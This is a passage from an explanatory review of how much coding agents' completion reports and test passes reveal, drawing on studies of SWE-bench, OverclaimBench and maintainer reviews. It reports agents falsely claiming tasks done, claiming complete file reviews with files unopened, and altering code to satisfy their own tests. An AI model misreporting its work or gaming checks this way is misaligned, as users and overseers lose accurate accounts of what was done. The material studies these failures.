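### 225 passing tests and a false "Done"

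In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to update a pull request from a contributor's fork (the contributor's own copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." However, it had pushed to a new branch in the project's main repository. The pull request took its code from a branch in the fork, so the pull request had not changed.

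The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent first tried pushing to a different branch name, which had no effect. It then found that it had the wrong repository, pushed the merge to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new commit and could be merged.

The agent had done the merge and the push, and the tests had passed, but it wrongly concluded that the task was finished. The tests checked the merged code and would have passed wherever the agent had pushed it, or if it had not pushed it at all. The 225 passes were therefore no evidence either way about whether the pull request had been updated (a likelihood ratio of 1), and more tests of the same kind would have added nothing. Comparing the pull request's latest commit with the agent's own would have settled the question in seconds. The passes were still useful evidence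 about the merged code, which the agent did not have to rewrite.

### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues started with cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They compared each disputed claim with the log and sorted 339 claims into four categories. They could not resolve another 56 because the log did not show the relevant state of the work.

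| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", with the merge in the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", from filtered output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A possible cause of silent audio, reported as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check of the previous version |

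The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In 110 claims in the largest category, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing, and in 71 it promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition. For example, one of these 71 came from an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page always requested 100 results, so the new default never took effect. In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result, such as the mock-client test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

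These shares cover only problems that users noticed and agents admitted. Users probably notice a missing feature sooner than a misread line of output, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than these figures suggest.

To gauge how common the problem is, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it asserted something identifiable beyond what the log established; the absence of a test was not enough. The percentage measures how often reports were unfaithful, not how often the work was wrong. A miscounted list of files makes a report unfaithful just as a false claim of a working fix does, while an accurate report on a faulty patch doesn't add to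 the figure. Yang and colleagues caution that the figure describes their sample, not SWE-chat as a whole.

Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.29 messages and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The recorded time excludes the time before each user reply, so it does not measure how long people spent on the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software and would have occurred regardless of what the agent reported.

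### Automatic comparison with the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the log that preceded it. It picks out the claims that can be checked, looks for the relevant records and gives a verdict on each claim, along with the evidence. The four categories guide what it looks for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

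On 2,356 claims that people had labelled, FaithDetector found 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline found 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These percentages imply that about 484 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector caught about 421 of them, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 others. Its macro-F1, a score that combines missed and wrongly flagged claims for both classes, was 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline.

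Only FaithDetector caught the claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button. One of its false alarms was about a report that an installation command had created a certain file. The people labelling the claims accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector required a record confirming that the file existed.

The test shows that a model can often tell when a report claims more than the log supports, but not that it can tell whether the code works. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked models to judge from transcripts whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and no model or prompt achieved an AUROC above 0.65. FaithDetector would also miss a bug that no command exposed, because the log would contain no trace of it.

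### How far a completion report raises the odds

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) compares completion reports with hidden tests, which makes it possible to calculate a likelihood ratio. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, with 574 steps in total. Each step is a substantial request, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter to the next version, and has a time limit of two to four hours. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one. A hidden verifier then grades the step and, in most tasks, also retests earlier behaviour.

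Nine models attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps but completing every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts. Grok 4.7 did worst, at 13.9% and 1.4%. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

Zeng and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final reports from 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. Agents reported completion and named no gap in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed steps. In another 26% of failed steps, they named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Only 3% of failed steps ended with a report that cited the time limit, and 19% ended with no report.

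The likelihood ratio of a completion report that names no gap is therefore:

73% ÷ 52% ≈ 1.4

Across all models, 35% of steps passed. A report of finished work raises the odds that a step passed from 35:65 to about 49:65, or a probability of 43%, so the step is still more likely to have failed. Any other ending has a likelihood ratio of 27 ÷ 48, or about 0.56, and lowers the probability to 23%.

The result of the previous step predicted whether a step would pass much better than the agent's report did. Agents passed 70.2% of steps after a pass and 14.1% after a failure. This gap is partly due to the design, since an unrepaired fault can make the next step fail too. But a user who had run a good test on the earlier work would still have learned far more about the latest step than one who had only read the report on it.

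The models differ in how much their reports reveal. The ratios below follow from the rounded failure rates that Zeng and colleagues give.

| Model | Steps passed | Steps passed when the report named no gap | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% | 1.35 |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% | 1.4 |

Reports from the two Claude models are more informative because they mention problems more often. They named a gap in 68% and 52% of the models' failed steps, compared with at most 37% for any other model. Even so, which model did the work matters more than what its report says. A step that Grok 4.7 reported as fully complete had an 18% chance of passing, compared with 57% for Opus 5.5's steps overall.

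A completion report can be reasonable even when the step fails, because a single failing check can fail the whole step. In the tasks that ask for faster code, the result must also run faster than a reference solution, and in 88.2% of the failures there, the code was correct but too slow. An agent could honestly regard such work as finished, so the ratio of 1.4 measures how well reports predict the grade, not how often agents misdescribe their work.

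In other cases, the agent saw evidence of the problem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the value NaN ("not a number") where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Another, running Claude Fable 5.1, dismissed its own type checker's warnings about 11 methods.

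Some agents' reports give no information about whether the work succeeded. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps such as email and calendars, agents end a task by recording success or failure. Advani found that two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, a small study of business software, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) found that the agent almost always reported success. They suggest that, unlike coding mistakes, poor business decisions such as ordering from the wrong supplier often produce no error message.

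### Files that agents never opened

An agent that fails hidden tests may still have reported success in good faith, because it didn't know about the fault. Smyth and colleagues studied a claim that leaves less room for honest error, an agent's claim that it had looked at all the files it was supposed to review. Their OverclaimBench has five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The files for each task together fit within the amount of text a model can take in at once. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

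In 67.9% of 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. A report that mentions no gap is therefore weak evidence of a complete review. Such reports came from 622 incomplete reviews and at most 366 complete ones, so at most 37% of them followed a complete review, compared with 32% of all reports.

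The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report, meaning one that falsely claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%, so counting only false claims would miss most of its misleading reports.

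The researchers had planted defects in the material. Agents that left files unopened but claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users at least had a warning. Opening a file did not guarantee a proper check. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, in some reports it restated the flawed step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the proof line by line.

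In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, helper agents that take over part of the work. With subagents required, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because there were fewer incomplete reviews, even though the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

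Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. They also deliberately made thorough review demanding in their tasks, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. Their rates are therefore not evidence of what is typical in everyday coding work.

### Why the rates differ

Zhang's study, by contrast, covers everyday use. It looked for overselling in about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own coding work. Overselling means leading a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or better verified than the evidence supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. While developing the rubric, the team used a second model to argue against the severe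 verdicts.

Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Zhang's figures for overselling of any severity in the same sessions are 34.7% and 5.7%, so the rate depends on where one sets the severity threshold.

The other studies differ in what they count and in their denominators. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

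| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Any overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | The same sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-report | 16,118 episodes with a developer's objection | 22.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Completion reported, no gap named | Failed steps | 52% |
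| Advani | Success recorded | Failed AppWorld tasks with a recorded status | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Complete review claimed or gap unmentioned | Reviews with unopened files | 80.4% |

The three highest rates are shares of failures or incomplete work, so they can't be compared directly with shares of all sessions. In the data from Zeng and colleagues, for example, agents reported completion without naming a gap in 52% of failed steps. These same steps made up 57% of all steps with such a report and 34% of all steps.

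The first two rows may not count the same cases, even though they look alike. Yang and colleagues examined one report per session and counted even small errors, such as a wrong number of files. Zhang's rubric covers every message to the user and texts such as commit messages, but counts a claim only if it would mislead a reasonable user and an accurate statement was easy to make. Zhang also notes that omissions are hard to detect, so the true rate could be higher.

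Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions that Zhang judged for overselling, so the SWE-chat rate mostly describes one model from early 2026. Transluce's own sessions involved different users and tasks, and the study does not establish why overselling was so much rarer there. The AppWorld results come from still older models, such as GPT-4o.

The same models can falsely claim success far more often in some settings than in others. In Advani's customer-service tests, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result, for instance by looking at the phone the agent was supposed to fix. Advani cautions that showing that this independent check caused the difference would require testing more settings of this kind.

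Tang and colleagues found that the rate of episodes with a developer's objection fell between September 2024 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those episodes. This suggests that reporting improved more slowly than the rest of the agents' work, at least in the cases that developers noticed. It doesn't show that agents misreported their work more often, because a share can grow while the total shrinks.

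## What a passing test establishes

In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, a report of finished work raised the odds that a step had passed by a factor of only about 1.4. Most programmers would expect to learn more from a test run. The argument for trusting execution over self-report has four premises:

1. The result of a test depends on what the program does, not on what the agent says about it.
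2. Wrong programs fail the tests much more often than right ones.
3. The tests' mistakes are independent of the program's mistakes.
4. The agent can change the result only by improving the program.

If all four premises hold, a pass is good evidence even when the agent is overconfident or dishonest. Premise 3 fails if the agent misreads the issue and writes its own tests to match that misreading, and premise 4 fails if the agent edits the tests. But the first two premises can fail even when the tests are hidden and the agent doesn't try to cheat.

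### How far a pass raises confidence

Suppose that 35% of an agent's patches are correct, as with GPT-5.2-Codex in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Suppose also, for illustration, that a test suite passes 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 2,000 patches, 700 are correct and 1,300 are wrong. The suite passes 665 of the correct patches and 260 of the wrong ones, so 665 of the 925 passing patches are correct. A pass therefore raises confidence that a patch is correct from 35% to about 72%.

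The table compares this suite with three other invented ones. One of them checks only that the module imports, meaning Python can load the file without an error.

| Suite | Right patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of being right after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative suite | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 72% | 3% |
| Import check only | 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 35% | 0% |
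| Catches more faults | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 84% | 3% |
| Too strict | 60% | 20% | 3 | 62% | 21% |

All four suites would print the same message after a pass. Passing the import check adds almost no confidence, because almost every wrong patch loads too. Failing it is still informative, since a module that doesn't load can't be right.

How much confidence a pass justifies depends mostly on the share of wrong patches that pass. In the illustrative suite, halving that share raises confidence after a pass from 72% to 84%. If the suite instead accepted every correct patch, confidence would rise only to 73%.

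### From the program to the recorded result

Premise 1 is about how a program's behaviour comes to be reported as "passed". A test runner prints a log, a script extracts the results, and a person or an agent reads a summary. Errors can enter at each step. For example, one agent kept only the "Checked" lines of Biome's output and reported "All clean."

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's script misread log entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. The lists of required tests contained errors for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a repaired script and corrected lists, 79 patches that had counted as passes became failures.

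A program can also interfere with the tests run on it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early repair benchmark for PHP in which the patched interpreter helped run the checks on itself, so a fault in the interpreter could affect the verdict.

Flaky tests also weaken the link between test results and correctness. OpenAI notes that some SWE-bench tests failed spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. Even low failure rates add up, because a patch must pass every test. If each of 52 tests fails by chance 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct patch passes them all only 59% of the time (0.99^52).

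The usual remedy is to rerun the suite after a failure. With up to three runs, the right patch passes 93% of the time. But some faults are intermittent, such as two processes that occasionally write to the same file at once. A wrong patch whose fault appears in half of all runs would pass at least one of three runs 88% of the time. Rerunning therefore helps right patches pass but also lets more wrong ones through, and readers can't see this tradeoff in a record that keeps only the final result.

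Most of these problems have practical fixes. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the names of the tests that ran, each test's outcome and the full log, so that a reader can tell a real pass from a skipped test or a misread line.

### Oracles, coverage and mutation testing

A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty code on an input that triggers the fault and compares the outcome with a correct expectation. Test adequacy is how well a suite does this, and no single measurement captures it.

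A test's expected result comes from its oracle. According to Wu and colleagues, the oracle may be an assertion already in the repository, a new test written from the requirement, a reference implementation or a reviewer's judgement. Any of these can be wrong. Assertions copied from a buggy program's output preserve the bug, and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests that pass only if the output contains the original developer's typos. Running more tests with a faulty oracle repeats its errors.

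The way SWE-bench is built doesn't guarantee that its tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones either. A fail-to-pass test is known to fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution, but nobody has run it on the many other possible patches.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence that the code works, because a test can run a line without checking its effect. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django's command for opening a PostgreSQL database. The command passes the password in an environment variable, which has to be text, so the reference solution first converts the password to text. The original test ran the relevant line, but its password was already text, so 25 patches without the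 conversion passed.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, puts a small fault into each, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many copies fail the tests. If 80 of 100 faulty copies fail, 20% get through, the same rate assumed for wrong patches in the illustrative suite. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so no fair test could catch them, and they must be excluded from the count.

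The estimate carries over to a coding agent only if the agent's mistakes resemble the artificial ones, and they often won't. An agent that has run the visible tests has usually thrown out the versions that crash, and its remaining mistakes are harder to find than a swapped sign. *SWE-ABS* therefore used GPT-5 to write plausible but wrong variants of the reference solution that still passed the existing tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determined which variants were relevant and behaved differently from the reference. GPT-5 then wrote tests to catch those variants.

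GPT-5, given the issue and the reference solution, wrote extra tests that exposed at least one false pass in 190 of the 500 Verified tasks. Further tests for lines that were still uncovered added 8 tasks, and tests aimed at the faulty variants from mutation testing added another 53, bringing the total to 251. This suggests that most of the remaining weakness lay in what the tests checked rather than which lines they ran.

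### The 3/n bound

There is a classical guarantee that needs no estimate of how often wrong programs pass. Let p be the share of real uses on which a program fails. If someone draws n test inputs independently from real use, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The failure rate at which such a clean run has only a 5% chance follows from:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

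After n passes in a row, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate that many consecutive passes would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is 3% for 100 tests and 0.1% for 3,000.

The 95% describes the method. If someone states this bound whenever a program passes all n tests, their chance of stating a false bound is at most 5% for each program tested, whatever the true failure rates are. It does not mean that this program has a 95% chance of meeting the bound. That claim would need a prior, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule. The bound also never reaches zero, so it can't show that a program is correct.

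For the 52 tests of a typical SWE-bench task, the formula gives a failure rate below about 6%, but the figure would be meaningless, because unit tests break nearly every assumption behind it:

- Developers pick the inputs by hand. They don't draw them from real use.
- Many tests call the same function with similar inputs, so 50 of them may carry little more information than five.
- The formula assumes that the oracle notices every failure, and the Django password test shows how it may not.
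- The program has to be finished before anyone draws the tests. An agent that revises its patch until the visible tests pass has fitted the patch to those tests.

Hand-picked tests can also be far better than random ones. Suppose one username in a million ends in a line break. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million would take about three million random usernames, but a developer who has read the issue can test that case with one. A good unit test is strong evidence about the fault its author had in mind, but it may provide none about faults nobody thought of.

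A team can get closer to the bound's assumptions by replaying recorded requests through the old and new versions of a program and comparing the responses. The old version serves as the oracle, so this works only for behaviour that the patch should leave unchanged.

### How often wrong patches pass

Since the bound rarely applies, researchers have to measure the share of wrong patches that pass. They have mostly done this by retesting patches that passed SWE-bench more rigorously.

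For *UTBoost*, GPT-4o wrote additional tests, and the researchers looked for patches that had passed the original tests but gave different results from the reference solution on the new ones. Two of the researchers then reviewed each discrepancy by hand. One issue in the plotting library seaborn required making a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test had values missing from both. A patch by an IBM agent removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two ended up with different lengths. The patch passed the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

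The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 Verified tasks had tests that were too weak, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. This 15.7% error rate covers only tasks known to have weak tests, so the rate among all passing patches would be lower. Including errors in reading the log, *UTBoost* counts 169 false passes on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that overlaps with Verified.

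Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's whole test suite, not just the test files that SWE-bench uses, on 877 passing patches from three agents. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed. They then generated tests designed to distinguish each patch from the reference solution, and 260 patches behaved differently from it on at least one test. The full suite had missed 215 of those 260, so the two checks find largely different problems.

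A patch can behave differently and still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because the issue didn't specify what should happen. From this they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, counting every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as incorrect would raise the estimate to about 31%, so the true figure depends heavily on unwritten requirements.

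*SWE-ABS*, which shares its lead author with *UTBoost*, uses new tests to recheck 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents that ranked highest on Verified at the end of 2025. The *UTBoost* tests rejected 105 of these patches, while the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The original tests were no better on SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks. The average score fell by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on Verified.

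Stronger tests can be wrong too. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks whose tests required incidental details of the reference solution, and corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%.

These counts allow a rough check on the assumption that the illustrative suite passes 20% of wrong patches. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed the original tests and 8,857 also passed the new ones. If the new tests are always right and the original ones never rejected a right patch, then 6,143 attempts were wrong, and 36% of those passed the original tests. That gives a pass a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8. Passing patches are still right 80% of the time, but mainly because 59% of all attempts were right. For the top agent, 44% of wrong patches passed. This may be partly a selection effect,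 since ranking agents by the original tests favours those whose mistakes the tests miss.

Weaker models produce false passes as well. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that worked in both the original code and the reference solution. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. The rule misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the problem. It may also flag some correct patches. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the supposed false passes without knowing the verdicts, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

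An audit by the company Datacurve, which VentureBeat reported in May 2026, found a smaller problem. It used a language model to judge 30 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with ten model configurations and three attempts each. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. If these are shares of all wrong and all right patches, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 76 ÷ 8.5, or about 9, and would raise confidence from 35% to 83%. The difference from the *SWE-ABS* figure may come from the agents, the tasks or the judge, and it shows that a single pass rate for wrong patches would describe tests in general poorly.

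### Tests that reject right patches

A test that wrongly fails correct patches mainly makes a failure weaker evidence that a patch is wrong. In the table above, a patch that fails the overly strict suite has a 21% chance of being correct, instead of 3%. A pass also becomes weaker evidence that a patch is correct, dropping from 72% to 62%, because fewer correct patches pass.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for this kind of fault in 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For example, one task for the code checker pylint asked for diagrams that show Python type hints, but the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description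 never mentions. Any solution without a function of that name fails, however it behaves. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The original fix for one SymPy function resolved three issues and came with tests for all three, but the task description covers only one.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. But the 82 tasks it represents set a minimum of 16% for all 500, which is more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated for flawed tasks of all kinds. The audit did not measure how many wrong patches pass.

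Over-strict tests can also affect which models pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A pass on such a task is partly evidence of what was in the model's training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of its 731 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew the recommendation. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agent review, so people and agents may differ in how readily they notice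 missing checks.

A repaired edition followed in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports defects in 480 tasks, or 66%, of which the team repaired 391 and discarded 89. This count is broader than OpenAI's and includes faults in the environment and instructions that give away the tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that agents had flagged, and they validated each repair by having the task solved again without access to the original solution.

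The strongest evidence that such tests reject correct patches comes from SWE-Gym, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. They found faulty tests in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. In a sample of 512 tasks, faulty tests appeared in 74% of those the model never solved in eight attempts and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Stating the missing requirement in the issue raised the number of passes out of eight by an average of 2.1. In one task, a single added sentence raised it from zero to seven. When every attempt at a task fails, there is reason to suspect the tests as well as the patches.

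### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

A patch can also work correctly and still not be what a project wants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decide whether they would merge each one. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All the patches in the main analysis had passed SWE-bench's tests.

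Reviewers vary in strictness, so METR included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the average merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. The reported margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with only 47 patches.

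The gap doesn't measure how often tests passed faulty code, because some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't check. Others were for faults in the main function or for breaking other code. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automatic checks and had to judge behaviour largely by reading the code. METR found that the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so personal standards may explain some of that variation.

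Failing results were more reliable than passing ones in this sample. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share for which the tests fail a valid patch could be as high as 19%. Unlike the tasks in OpenAI's audit, these weren't chosen for being hard to solve.

Estimates of what agents can do depend heavily on whether success is judged by tests or by maintainers. METR estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the exact lengths unstable because most of the tasks are short, but it considers the difference between the two standards robust. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond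 to a review, whereas human contributors normally can, so the result applies to patches merged without revision.

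## Tests written by the agent and agreement between several solutions

Suppose an issue says that a customer can order "up to 10" tickets. An agent takes this to mean fewer than 10, writes code that rejects an order of 10, and then writes a test that expects the rejection. The test passes even though both the code and the test are wrong.

A pass is good evidence only if the test's mistakes are independent of the program's, and here one misreading caused both. In the earlier example, a suite that passed 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones raised confidence in a patch from 35% to 72%. Suppose instead that three-quarters of the wrong patches come from misreadings that the agent's tests share. All of those patches pass, along with 20% of the other wrong ones, so 80% of wrong patches pass overall. Out of 2,000 patches, 665 correct and 1,040 wrong patches pass, so a pass raises confidence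 only from 35% to 39%.

A failure would still be informative, because the same suite fails 35 correct patches and 260 wrong ones, so a patch that fails has only a 12% chance of being correct. But users rarely see one, because, as Zeng and colleagues observed, agents typically keep working until the public tests or their own tests pass. Sometimes agents break the code to make a test pass. In one run on mail software, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of the arguments in a command for moving messages to satisfy a test it had written. The new order contradicted the official specification, which was in the agent's workspace.

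### Agents that test their own patches

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined runs by six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The prompt recommended testing edge cases, but the agents did not have to. The researchers searched each run for new Python files with the usual test names. The table's last column gives the likelihood ratio of finding such a file, calculated from their counts.

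| Model | Tasks solved | Wrote tests in solved tasks | Wrote tests in unsolved tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 63.3% | 56.6% | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.8% | 0% | Too few cases |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 92.3% | 84.5% | 1.09 |

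The fact that an agent wrote tests is almost no evidence that its patch is right. GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 while writing test files in only three of them. It may have tested more often, since the count leaves out scripts not named as tests and checks typed directly into the command line.

Many of these test files leave the agent to judge whether the output is right. Across the five models that wrote tests regularly, the files contained 41,360 statements that print a value and only 8,774 assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. A printed value is evidence from running the code, but an agent that has misread the issue will judge it by the wrong standard. Depending on the model, 15% to 20% of the assertions check only that something exists or has the right type, and most wrong patches would pass such a check.

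Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none.

| Model and instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as intended | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 322 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 185 | 17 | 22 | −5 |
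| Kimi K2 Thinking, no tests | 342 | 43 | 56 | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no tests | 376 | 48 | 57 | −9 |

None of the net changes is statistically significant. The drop in token use was clearer, with Kimi reading 49% fewer tokens without tests and DeepSeek 33% fewer. Testing may still have a modest benefit, because both models solved slightly fewer tasks without it, and Kimi's counts are compatible with a true loss of about six percentage points.

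The experiment measures whether writing tests helps an agent solve tasks. Chen and colleagues did not compare the final results of the agent's tests with those of the hidden tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much a user should trust a patch that passes the agent's own tests. If agents nearly always revise until their tests pass, nearly all patches will pass them, whether correct or not, and a pass will be little evidence that a patch is correct (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

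### Self-written tests on short problems

A model's own tests can be more informative when it writes them separately from the program and does not revise the program afterwards. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports an experiment with this setup, using five open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of short Python problems. Each model wrote one program per problem. In a separate request, it wrote ten tests from the problem description alone and was instructed not to implement the function. The share of these tests that the program passed was used as the confidence score, and official tests that the model never saw determined whether the program was correct.

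The table compares this score with the average token entropy over the five tokens where the model was least certain. The combined score uses both, plus a measure of similarity among ten plain-language plans for the same problem. All figures are AUROCs averaged over the four problem sets.

| Model | Self-written tests | Token entropy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.800 |
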